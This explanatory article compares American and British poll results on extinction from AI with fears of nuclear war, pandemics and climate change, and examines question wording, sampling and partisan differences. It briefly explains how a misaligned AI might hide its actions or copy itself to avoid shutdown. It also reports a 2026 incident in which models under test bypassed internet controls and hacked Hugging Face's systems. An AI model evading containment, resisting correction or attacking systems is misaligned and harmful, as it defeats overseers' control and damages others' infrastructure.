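# Public and Elite Attitudes toward Existential Risk from AI, Compared with Other Large-Scale Risks

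## What is being compared, and how attitudes are measured

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of people's control over their future. Alan Turing and other founders of computing worried that machines would escape human control, but the wider public came to the question much later. In mid-2023, as NDTV recounts, leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In September 2026, pollsters published at least four national surveys of Americans on the dangers of AI.

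Studies of attitudes toward AI risk are easy to misread because "fear of AI" can mean several things and the people who express it come from very different groups.

### What the fear is about

*Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that some writers use "existential risk" only for human extinction, while others use it for any very large danger to the species. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes extinction from permanent disempowerment. Permanent disempowerment, in which people survive under machines they can never overrule, is also an existential catastrophe, but a poll question about "the end of the human race" would not cover it. A global catastrophe kills a large share of humanity without necessarily ending it, and forecasting studies often set the threshold at 10% of people dying within five years.

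The case for worry starts from the fact that engineers train modern AI systems instead of writing out their behaviour line by line, so they cannot fully predict which goals a system will pursue. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science for policymakers, describes a small example. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

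This hardly matters in a game, but it could matter enormously in a superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task. A system with the wrong goal will usually achieve less of that goal if people switch it off or retrain it, so a capable enough system might hide its actions or copy itself elsewhere to stop them. The mathematician I. J. Good recognized the difficulty in 1965. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention humanity needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

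Researchers call the feared outcome loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report* defines this as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. It would require a system that can undermine control, tends to do so, and is deployed in a way that gives it the opportunity. Sceptics think AI will never have that ability, or expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also counts cases in which people passively cede control, without any hostile act by a machine. Few poll questions distinguish respondents who picture people gradually ceding control from those who picture a machine revolt.

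*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026) reviewed existing experiments, scored them for validity, and concluded that current and near-term models may have some of the properties relevant to loss of control. It rated the overall plausibility as weak because the tests are immature, but did not conclude that the risk is low.

### The dangers people set beside it

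YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked American adults which things were most likely to cause human extinction, and the list included nuclear war, climate change, a pandemic and an asteroid. AI is usually compared with these risks, which differ a good deal in how much anyone can know about them. Astronomers can count asteroids and estimate how often large ones strike. Pandemics have a long historical record, nuclear war has a very short one, and climate scientists have physical models that they can check against measurements. Nobody has observed a superintelligence, so estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe rely more on argument and judgement than estimates for an asteroid strike do.

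Inequality often appears in the same debates, but it already exists, it comes in degrees, and governments can widen or narrow it year by year. It therefore makes little sense to ask for the probability that inequality will happen. Pollsters can compare it neatly with extinction only by asking how much people worry about each or where they rank them. AI may also be one of the causes of inequality. The *International AI Safety Report* warns that the technology could shift earnings from workers to the owners of capital and widen gaps between countries. A person can therefore worry a great deal about AI because of inequality and never think about extinction.

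### Four measures that headlines run together

**Concern** is how worried people say they are. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 38% of American adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. The headline figure of 73% combines the two groups. "Could potentially" covers even unlikely threats, and a worried answer can reflect how probable the event seems, how terrible it would be, or both.

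**Judged likelihood** is how probable people think the event is, expressed in words. The research firm Public First asked 2,064 American adults such a question in an online poll for Politico on 13–15 September 2026. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. A journalist could accurately write either that 17% expect AI to destroy humanity or that 63% see at least a moderate risk. "Moderate" also has no fixed meaning, so one person may use it for a chance of one in a hundred and another for one in three.

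A **numerical probability** removes that vagueness but creates other problems. People in the field use P(doom) for a person's stated probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, but they disagree on what counts as doom, or by when. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites a statement in which the AI researcher Geoffrey Irving put extinction at about 50% with no time limit. In another of its examples, Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Because the two estimates rest on different time frames and conditions, readers cannot tell from them which man is more pessimistic.

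Wording can greatly change experts' answers too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that AI researchers' median predicted date shifted by more than 69 years when surveyors asked about the full automation of labour instead of machines able to do most human professions as well as a typical person.

**Priority**, or salience, is how high an issue ranks among the things a person cares or votes about. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* series is a demanding test of priority because Gallup asks Americans to name the country's top problem without giving them a list.

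A hypothetical survey respondent, Dana, is very concerned that AI could threaten human survival, because she has read about it and can't bear the thought of her two children dying. She doesn't think it very likely, and when pressed for a number, she says 2%. Rent and health insurance will decide her vote, and AI is not among her top five issues. These answers are consistent, just as many parents dread a disease they know is rare and still spend the evening worrying about the electricity bill. But a newspaper could quote her accurately and count her either among the people terrified of AI or among the people unmoved by it.

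Real voters show a version of this pattern. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters conducted from 29 May to 3 June 2026. About 27% called human extinction from AI likely, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters called extinction likely and left AI out of their top two, which is more than nine in ten of those who called it likely. The headline's "don't care" goes too far, because a voter who may name only two issues can still care about a third.

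### The typical answer and the average answer

When survey answers are numerical probabilities, the choice of summary statistic can change the result as much as the choice of question. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In one question, which set no deadline, they asked for the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, both reported in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

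The median is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order, and the mean is their sum divided by their number. If ten researchers answer 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 5, 10, 10, 40 and 85%, the median is 5% and the mean is 16.3%, close to the real figures. If the two highest answers were 10% instead, the mean would fall to 5.8% and the median would stay at 5%. So a mean of 16% does not mean that a typical researcher believes 16%, and a median of 5% does not show that a minority gave far higher figures. A report that gives only one of the two therefore deserves some suspicion. The median is better for describing a typical member of a group. The mean is useful when every person's estimate should count in proportion to its size, as in a calculation of average expected harm.

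### Whose attitudes

The general public means all adults in a country, most of whom have no professional connection to AI. The best-known surveys of AI researchers, including those by Grace and colleagues, sample people who have published at leading AI conferences and in leading journals. Many of these researchers work on problems that have little to do with catastrophic risk. AI safety specialists work on preventing harm from advanced systems. They know the arguments best, but many entered the field because they were already worried, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Surveys of the wider profession may have the opposite bias, over-representing people who are optimistic about what AI can achieve.

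Event audiences can also be self-selected. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports how attendees at a Harvard University event answered an adapted version of the question put to researchers. Even before the event, their median answer was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% for the researchers. The wording and year also differed, but people who choose to attend an event about AI catastrophe are not a representative sample.

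Forecasters make predictions that others can later score. Superforecasters are generalists whom organisers chose for their accuracy in past tournaments, and they need not know much about AI. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports results separately for experts, superforecasters and the public. On when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success, superforecasters expected faster progress than AI experts did. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037.

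Executives run the companies that build AI, and politicians make the rules for them. Researchers seldom have a proper sample of either group, so the evidence consists mostly of speeches, interviews, signatures and decisions, all from people with something to gain or lose. Membership also overlaps, since a company head may be a trained researcher.

### How pollsters find the public

In a probability sample, the pollster selects people at random from nearly the whole population, so almost everyone has a known chance of selection. For Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), conducted in July, a contractor generated random landline and mobile numbers, and live interviewers called them. Other pollsters recruit a standing panel at random and then question its members online. An opt-in panel consists of people who volunteered, often for small rewards. The pollster then weights the answers, counting some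 people more and others less until the sample resembles the country. YouGov draws its samples from an opt-in panel. For CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), it weighted the answers of 2,051 adults by gender, age, race, education and 2024 presidential vote.

Weighting can correct an imbalance in age or education, but people who join online survey panels may also feel differently about technology from others of the same age and education, which is harder to correct. Pew Research Center (2018) accepted that carefully adjusted opt-in polls did well on presidential approval, but listed attitudes to science and technology among the subjects where their accuracy was still uncertain. A later and larger Pew test, *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels*, compared three panels of each type in 2021, with 29,937 interviews in all, and reached the conclusion in its title.

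Both sides of this debate have an interest in its outcome. Pew runs one of the panels it tested. Enns and Marshall (2026), who argue in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic* that random selection no longer guarantees a more accurate survey, work for a firm that sells both probability and opt-in surveys. It is reasonable to accept their point, prefer a probability sample where one exists, and still learn something from an opt-in poll that asks the same question over the years.

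Opt-in poll results need the most care when the answer is extreme. Good Authority's *A viral poll result got debunked. People are learning the wrong lesson* recounts how a YouGov poll seemed to show that a substantial share of young Americans denied the Holocaust, whereas a Pew probability sample found very few. Such a gap can arise when some respondents click at random. If 5 in 100 do so on a yes-or-no question, they add two or three false yeses, which would go unnoticed if the true figure were 50% but would roughly double a true figure of 2%. Likewise, if a small percentage of respondents say that AI will certainly kill everyone, many of them may have barely read the question.

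The published margin of error covers only the chance variation in who is sampled, not any of this. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) interviewed 1,320 adults between 16 June and 19 July 2026. For a result near 50%, a simple random sample of that size has a 95% margin of 1.96 × √(0.25 / 1,320), or about 2.7 percentage points. Weighting widens that margin. Annenberg estimates that weighting multiplies the variance by 1.67, and 2.7 × √1.67 gives roughly the 3.48 points it publishes. When two separate samples of this kind differ by less than about five points, chance alone could account for the gap.

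### The summer of 2026

Survey dates matter more than usual for 2026 because the setting changed between July and September. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July, models in an internal cybersecurity test bypassed the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The models were working as agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The evaluation group METR counted roughly 700 agents in the attack, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Anthropic and Meta then said that their own models had also hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training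 for two weeks, and in September it announced a wider pause. Also in September, a researcher left Anthropic with a public warning that AI could wipe out humanity, and colleagues echoed him. The break-ins fall well short of the lasting loss of control defined above, but they happened on real companies' servers, whereas in February the *International AI Safety Report* described models' attempts to undermine oversight as rudimentary behaviour in laboratories. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 69% of Americans said they had followed the news of AI companies calling for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

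## Polls of the public on extinction from AI

By mid-October 2026, after the break-ins at Hugging Face and the company heads' calls for a slowdown, at least four polling teams had asked Americans in some form whether AI threatens humanity. The published figures on the threat to human survival range from 17% to 73%, mostly because the teams worded the question and added up the answers differently. The shares of people choosing the strongest answer are fairly close across the polls.

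### The same fear on different scales

The highest figure comes from the Quinnipiac University Poll, in which 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned about human survival. Another 14% were not so concerned, and 11% were not concerned at all.

Politico and Public First asked Americans how large the risk is that AI will destroy humanity, and 63% saw at least a moderate risk, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Interfax's *Американцы полагают, что ИИ может уничтожить человечество* reports that 15% saw a very small risk, 7% saw none and 15% could not answer.

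ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos conducted the newest poll, questioning 2,545 adults from a randomly recruited panel on 9–13 October. *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, published by The Pulse of NH, reports that 33% saw a "high risk" of human extinction due to the growth of AI. Far more saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems (73%), eliminating many jobs (65%) or leaving people unable to make their own decisions without it (62%).

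Other polls asked whether extinction from AI was likely. In an October 2025 Yahoo News/YouGov poll, 53% of Americans said it was, compared with 27% of registered voters in a June 2026 poll by The Argument.

| Poll | Dates | What respondents judged | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released 30 September 2026 | Concern about a threat to human survival | 38% very, 35% somewhat concerned |
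| Politico with Public First | 13–15 September 2026 | Size of the risk that AI destroys humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| ABC, Post and Ipsos | 9–13 October 2026 | Size of the risk of human extinction | 33% high risk |
| Yahoo News with YouGov | October 2025 | Likelihood | 53% likely |
| The Argument | 29 May–3 June 2026 | Likelihood of human extinction | 27% likely |

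The figures of 73%, 63% and 33% from the three autumn polls are not directly comparable, because the first two include people who chose a middle answer and the ABC figure does not. Without the middle answers, 38% were very concerned, 37% thought the risk significant or worse, and 33% called it high. Because the samples were separate, it is unclear whether these are the same sort of people, and being very concerned about something is different from thinking it probable. Still, three teams using three scales all found that about a third or slightly more gave a strong answer, which is probably the most dependable finding in this group of polls.

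The share of undecided people also depends on the format. Nearly everyone in the Quinnipiac poll picked a level of concern, whereas 15% of Politico's respondents could not place the risk. But about 14% of respondents also took neither side when YouGov asked about concern in February 2026, so the difference may be due more to a visible "not sure" option on online forms than to people finding it harder to estimate a probability than to say how concerned they are.

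### How much is timing

Some of the spread may reflect real changes in opinion, because the summer's events could have frightened people between one poll and the next. The best check is a question that pollsters repeated word for word. In September, 53% told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, little changed from March. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that, on another repeated question, the share of adults more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and was 52% again in June 2026.

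Neither question mentions extinction, and Pew's last survey ended before the July break-ins, so worry about human survival could have risen while general unease stayed level. On YouGov's repeated question about extinction, concern rose by 19 points among liberals between 2023 and September 2026 and fell by one point among conservatives. If liberals, moderates and conservatives are equally numerous and moderates moved half as far as liberals, the average rise is about nine points over three years. By comparison, the Quinnipiac and ABC headline figures, published within about two weeks of each other, differ by 40 points.

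The gap between the two likelihood polls, 53% in the Yahoo poll and 27% in the other, is more plausibly due to wording and answer options than to timing or sampling. Answers depend, for example, on whether a question sets a time limit and whether it offers "somewhat likely" as a choice. The lower figure came eight months after the higher one, and news in the intervening months gave people more reason to worry, which should have raised the figure. One poll covered adults and the other registered voters, but that difference could hardly halve the result.

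YouGov has directly tested whether alarming context affects how much concern people report. Critics faulted its first poll on the subject in 2023 because respondents had read about a proposed pause and "profound risks" before they said how concerned they were. YouGov then ran a version without that lead-in and let people answer that extinction from AI was impossible. The results were almost identical, with 18% very concerned, 28% somewhat concerned and 10% choosing "impossible". Changing the answer scale, however, can affect results a great deal.

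### Machines, or people with machines

An AI system could threaten human survival if nobody controls it or if someone uses it as a weapon. When Quinnipiac asked respondents which concerned them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents harming humanity. Another 2% volunteered that there would be no harm.

CBS News asked about the dangers separately in its poll of 16–18 September and found the same order. Most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried about misuse. Quinnipiac made respondents choose one danger, so its 33% undercounts the people who worry about uncontrolled machines, because it leaves out those who fear both but chose misuse. Still, the 33% suggests that many of the 73% worry mainly about people misusing AI, so researchers who cite the 73% as a measure of public fear of losing control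 of AI overstate that fear.

### Liberals and conservatives

In 2023, liberals and conservatives were about equally likely to be concerned about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth", at 42% and 45% respectively, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By September 2026, the share had risen to 61% among liberals and was 44% among conservatives.

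Another pair of polls suggests that the partisan gap may have reversed. In May 2023, Reuters/Ipsos found that 70% of people who had voted for Donald Trump in 2020 thought AI could threaten humanity, compared with 60% of Joe Biden's voters. In the Politico poll of September 2026, 70% of Kamala Harris's voters and 60% of Trump's saw at least a moderate risk. The two polls used different questions, so the matching percentages are partly coincidence.

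One explanation is that people take cues from their own party's leaders. Trump has called the warnings a "hoax" and presents AI as a race that America must win. Data from Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* fit this explanation. Between late 2024 and August 2026, a period in which the presidency changed hands, confidence in AI fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans.

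However, conservatives' fear of extinction stayed level while Republicans' confidence rose. It should have fallen if cues were the only cause. Alarming news may have offset reassurance from the White House. Yearly figures for each group would help to settle this. If liberals' fear began rising well before January 2025, the presidency is less likely to be the main cause.

Liberals may also have soured on AI in general, with fear of extinction rising alongside their other worries about it. In the ABC poll, 66% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans saw a high risk that AI would increase economic inequality. That 30-point gap is nearly twice the 16-point gap on extinction (40% and 24%). The Associated Press also found that about two-thirds of Democrats were highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from about half in 2025, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans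 Fear AI Could End Humanity*. One would expect this pattern if Democrats had come to view AI more negatively overall, but it doesn't establish which worry came first.

Who delivers the warnings may also matter. Engagious (2026), a message-testing firm, argued to respondents that they should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. The firm finished this test by the end of August, before the most prominent warnings of September. Testing an argument on respondents gives weaker evidence than a record of how real voters changed their minds, but the result suggests that the same news can affect liberals and conservatives to different degrees.

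Age could also explain part of the split. Young Americans lean liberal, and in Pew's series the share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026, while among people aged 50 to 64 it fell from 59% to 47%. YouGov also compared different samples of liberals, and some people who called themselves liberal in 2026 may not have done so in 2023. Of these explanations, partisan cues combined with a general souring fit the figures best, but the evidence is circumstantial.

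### Why Politico found so little difference

Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) took the Politico results as a sign that both sides share the same fear. The destruction of humanity was almost certain according to 17% of both Trump and Harris voters, and nearly equal shares saw a moderate risk (27% of Trump voters and 29% of Harris voters). Harris voters were more likely to see a significant risk, at 26% compared with 17% of Trump voters.

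The gap in the headline measure is about ten points, and almost all of it comes from one answer. If Public First reached roughly 650 voters for each candidate, chance alone would seldom produce a gap larger than about five points, so the difference is probably real, though modest.

YouGov's 17-point gap is larger partly because YouGov compared liberals with conservatives. Harris's and Trump's voters both included many moderates, who would narrow the gap between them. YouGov also asked about concern, which seems to divide people more than their estimates of the risk do. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), a poll from 18–21 September, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. That 24-point gap covers every kind of risk from AI, including risks to jobs and the environment.

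The ABC poll is harder to reconcile with Politico's. It asked about the size of the risk, grouped people by party and still found a gap of 16 points. Its "high risk" answer resembles Politico's top two answers combined, which 43% of Harris voters and 34% of Trump voters chose. The divide may have widened in the month between the polls, when Trump clashed publicly with people who wanted to slow AI down, or the results may differ because ABC compared party members while Politico compared voters. CBS News reported that views on AI did not closely follow age or partisanship. The safest reading is that Democrats have become more worried than Republicans by somewhere between 10 and 20 points, while a large minority of Republicans remain worried.

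### Age, sex, education and country

Young adults have become as negative about AI in general as older adults, or more so. In Pew's surveys, the share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 29% in 2022 to 55% by June 2026, about the same as among people over 65. In Gallup (2026), 47% of people aged 18 to 29 said AI does more harm than good, up from 36% a year earlier, the largest rise of any age group. In the ABC poll, 65% of adults under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over.

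None of these questions is about extinction. According to Pew, 73% of young adults expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, which gives them an obvious reason other than extinction to dislike it. Their general dislike of AI therefore doesn't show that they are also the group most afraid of extinction.

The Politico and ABC polls offer too little evidence to say that fear of extinction is found mainly among women or people without degrees. The Express Tribune reports that concern in the Politico poll spanned gender and age groups, but gives no figures. Blaze Media asked Politico for a demographic breakdown and had received no reply by its deadline. Neither outlet breaks down the answers by education, nor does The Pulse of NH for the ABC poll.

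Politico's survey covered 12,407 adults in six countries. 72news.ru, a Russian news site, appears to have mislabelled some of the results. It gives the shares who see a danger from AI as 50.8% in Britain, 50.2% in Canada, 48.3% in France, 47.7% in the United States and 45.1% in Germany. The American figure is far below the 63% who saw at least a moderate risk, but it matches the 48% who wanted to pause development. If the figures do show support for a pause, that support varied by less than six points across these five rich countries. Spain seems to have been the least cautious, with 39.8% in favour of continuing development, compared with 31% in the United States. The survey did not cover China, India or any poorer country, where experience with AI and trust in government may be quite different.

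### People who have worked in technology

People who have worked in the technology industry were about as concerned as respondents overall that a technology would cause the end of the human race, according to a YouGov survey of 2,177 adult citizens conducted between 18 February and 1 March 2026. Among those who had ever worked in the industry, 43% were very or somewhat concerned, compared with 41% of all respondents.

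The two-point difference is not statistically meaningful. In YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026), 5% of the sample worked in the industry at the time and 11% had done so earlier, about 350 people in total. A group that size has a margin of error of more than five points, even before weighting.

The difference was slightly clearer in the share who were unconcerned, which was 51% among people with experience in the industry and 45% among all respondents. This is because people with industry experience were more likely to express a view. Among respondents who expressed one, 46% of the industry group and 48% of the whole sample were concerned, which is again a negligible difference.

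The question also did not mention AI, so someone thinking of nuclear weapons or an engineered virus could truthfully have answered "very concerned". Logically, at least as many people should worry about any technology as about AI alone, yet the 41% here is lower than the 46% who worried specifically about AI in YouGov's 2023 test. People probably think of a particular danger more readily when a question names it than when it refers only to "technology".

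"The technology industry" is an equally loose description, since it includes people who sell phones and people who maintain payroll software, and very few of them build advanced AI. The survey is good evidence that ordinary work in technology makes people neither more nor less likely to have this fear, but it is not a substitute for a survey of AI researchers.

### What people want done

Americans agree much more about safeguards than about extinction. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 91% said it was very or somewhat important for the country to establish guardrails for AI. In the same poll, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% were opposed. In YouGov's spring poll, *AI* (2026), 48% wanted much more regulation and 27% wanted somewhat more.

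Support for a pause depends heavily on the alternatives a poll offers. Quinnipiac offered four choices about the pace of AI development, and 30% said companies should stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, while 47% preferred to slow down. In Politico's poll, which offered two main positions, 48% agreed that AI is "good enough" and that developers should pause to reduce risks, and 31% wanted development to continue. CBS News also concluded that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

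Surveys find more support for a pause when they simply ask whether people support one. Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 adults in the autumn of 2025. Just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until safety is proven, whereas only 30% chose a very similar option in the Quinnipiac poll. Slow, heavily regulated development also had the support of nearly three-quarters of the institute's sample, so at least a third must have endorsed both. Many people who might have accepted a pause presumably took the milder option when Quinnipiac made them choose.

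Public support for a pause also predates the events of 2026. In April 2023, almost 70% of respondents to a YouGov poll endorsed a six-month pause on "some kinds of AI development". The gap between that figure and Politico's 48% does not show that support has fallen, because a temporary halt to some research is a much smaller request than an open-ended halt to more advanced models.

Partisan differences grow as the proposed policy gets stricter. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) calls partisan differences on AI regulation negligible and reports that voters prefer required safeguards to either a ban or no rules. The institute advocates regulation, but other pollsters have also found broad agreement. In a September poll covered by Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, about eight in ten adults, including most Democrats and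 Republicans, said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. But in the same poll, about three-quarters of Democrats and only half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. In Politico's poll, 58% of Harris voters and 44% of Trump voters favoured a pause.

People also support these policies for reasons unrelated to extinction. Engagious found that respondents backed six proposals, including a mandatory "kill switch" for use in a crisis and stronger export controls on AI chips, whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. Support for regulation is therefore weak evidence that voters fear extinction, and there is little reason to assume that the support would vanish if the fear did.

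Most Americans have little or no trust in the heads of AI companies. Quinnipiac found that 45% do not trust them at all and 29% trust them "not so much", while only 3% trust them a lot. Yet about half of the respondents in the Politico poll thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing. Someone can believe that an executive sincerely fears his own product and still not trust him to decide what happens to it. Trust in the government is little higher, with 49% of Americans in the ABC poll trusting neither party to handle AI.

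### What polls can show, and where they mislead

Polls are most useful when one team repeats the same question. YouGov's party split and Pew's shift among young adults are informative because the wording, whatever its faults, stayed the same. Polls can also show which of two policies people prefer when offered both. They are poor at measuring how probable the public thinks extinction is, because people interpret words such as "moderate" so differently.

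Some of these opinions are probably quite weakly held. On Politico's pause question, 16% of Trump voters and 13% of Harris voters answered "don't know", compared with 22% of all adults. People who voted for neither candidate must therefore have been far less sure. When a poll has no "don't know" option, such people have to choose an answer they may not hold a week later.

Further errors arise when the press reports the results. Politico wrote that 63% of Americans say AI "could destroy humanity one day", which is defensible, because even a moderate risk means that it could. Common Dreams turned this into a headline about the 63% who "fear" that AI could end humanity, but the question was about the size of the risk, and a person can see a moderate risk without fearing it.

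Interviews sometimes reveal details that poll percentages leave out. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern about AI was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also mentioned *Terminator*, the film in which robots turn on humanity, and said that people relate to it. He didn't know how things would turn out and saw nothing he could do about it. A pollster who asked him about human survival might well record him as concerned, but couldn't tell from that answer that he worried most about his job.

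## Surveys that set AI beside other dangers

To find out whether people fear AI more or less than dangers such as nuclear war, pollsters have to ask the same respondents about each one. In surveys about human extinction, AI usually ranks behind nuclear war, climate change and pandemics, but the size of the gap depends heavily on what respondents are asked to do. In April 2023, 46% of Americans in one poll said they were concerned about AI as a cause of extinction, while 4% in another named it the most likely cause.

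### Nine possible causes

YouGov asked 1,000 American citizens about nine possible causes of human extinction. It found that 66% were very or somewhat concerned about nuclear weapons, 66% about world war, 53% about a pandemic and 52% about climate change. AI came fifth at 46%, ahead of an act of God (42%), an asteroid (37%), a global inability to have children (31%) and an alien invasion (25%). YouGov does not appear to have repeated the poll, so it is unclear whether AI has since overtaken climate change or pandemics.

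The order changed when YouGov asked how likely each cause was. An act of God rose to third, with 62% calling it at least somewhat likely, and AI fell to seventh, with 44%. Many people evidently expect God to end the world but aren't worried about it. In YouGov's *The Rapture* (2025), only 17% said that thinking about the end of the world made them more scared than excited, while 52% felt neither. The share of people concerned about AI was almost equal to the share who thought it a likely cause.

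Before naming any causes, YouGov asked how concerned people were about the end of the human race in general, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. That was 23 points lower than the figure for nuclear weapons and three points lower than the figure for AI, even though anyone who worries about extinction from a particular cause should also worry about extinction in general. YouGov concluded that naming a cause makes people more likely to express concern, and called this an example of the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a specific event more probable than a broader one that includes it. One in ten respondents were also concerned about all nine causes, including aliens, so some of the concern about AI comes from people who would worry about almost any cause they were asked about.

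Among adults under 30, 60% were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those 65 and over, but concern about nuclear weapons did not vary with age. If about two-thirds of each group feared nuclear weapons, concern about AI was about six points lower among the young and more than 30 points lower among the old.

### Rating, picking and naming

A respondent who rates each danger separately can be concerned about all of them. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, instead asked 2,444 American adults to choose the single most likely cause of human extinction. Nuclear war came first with 42%, followed by climate change and an asteroid impact. A pandemic got 8% and AI 4%, which put AI last among the five dangers named. Someone who finds AI alarming but nuclear war slightly more alarming would add to AI's score in the YouGov ratings but not in this survey.

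YouGov has also let people pick up to three causes from a list. In its British polling of 2023, 55% picked nuclear war, 38% climate change, 29% a pandemic and 17% AI. Americans gave very similar answers in August 2025, when 16% picked AI. By late September AI had fallen to 12%, behind volcanoes and a religious apocalypse, though that drop is about as large as chance alone would normally produce between two such samples. Both American polls predate the incidents of 2026.

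Some surveys let people name the dangers themselves. In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults what was most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years and gave them three blank spaces for their answers. A language model sorted the answers into categories, and the researchers checked its work. Of the respondents, 58% mentioned climate change, 42% nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, 37% pandemics and 9% AI. When the Existential Risk Observatory asked a similar question earlier, about 7% of American and 11% of Dutch respondents mentioned AI.

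| Survey | Task | Top answer | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, US, April 2023 | Rate concern about each of nine causes | Nuclear weapons and world war, 66% each | 46%, fifth |
| YouGov, US, April 2023 | Rate the likelihood of each of nine causes | Nuclear weapons, 70% | 44%, seventh |
| Rethink Priorities, US, April 2023 | Pick the single most likely cause | Nuclear war, 42% | 4%, last of five |
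| YouGov, US, August 2025 | Pick up to three causes | Nuclear war, 55% | 16%, fifth |
| YouGov, US, September 2025 | Pick up to three causes | Nuclear war, 51% | 12%, seventh |
| Rethink Priorities, Britain, summer 2024 | Name three causes without a list | Climate change, 58% | 9% |

Nearly everyone in Rethink Priorities' British survey filled in all three spaces, whereas most people in YouGov's seem to have picked about two causes. The extra answers should have raised the score of every danger in the Rethink Priorities survey. Climate change did score higher there than in the YouGov poll (58% against 38%), but AI scored lower (9% against 17%). Rethink Priorities suggests that people may not think of AI until they see it on a list and then find it plausible, or that they may think of it but leave it out for fear of looking silly.

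Rethink Priorities' American survey gives a little support to the idea that people hold back their views. The median respondent guessed that 13% of other Americans thought AI at least moderately likely to cause extinction within ten years, but only 9% of respondents thought so themselves. People who hide an opinion may still attribute it to others, which would raise the guesses. But people misjudge one another for many reasons, and the simpler explanation, that AI does not readily come to mind, probably accounts for most of the gap.

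Even the top ranking can depend on how researchers group the answers. Climate change was the most common single category in the British survey. But when Rethink Priorities combined related categories, 75% of people had mentioned war of any kind or weapons of mass destruction, while 65% had mentioned climate change or other environmental damage.

### When climate change uses up the answers

Limiting people to three answers can distort comparisons between political groups. In YouGov's August 2025 poll, 18% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats picked AI, so Republicans looked slightly more afraid of it. But 56% of Democrats picked climate change and 35% picked a pandemic, compared with 12% and 19% of Republicans. Many Democrats therefore had only one choice left for AI or any other danger.

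Rethink Priorities suspected the same effect in Britain. Voters for Reform UK, a right-wing party, tended to be the most likely to name AI, even though the party's manifesto had not mentioned it. They were also much less likely than other voters to name climate change, which left them a choice for a less obvious danger. The researchers proposed checking this with a survey in which people rate each danger separately. When YouGov had Americans do so in 2023, liberals and conservatives were about equally concerned about AI.

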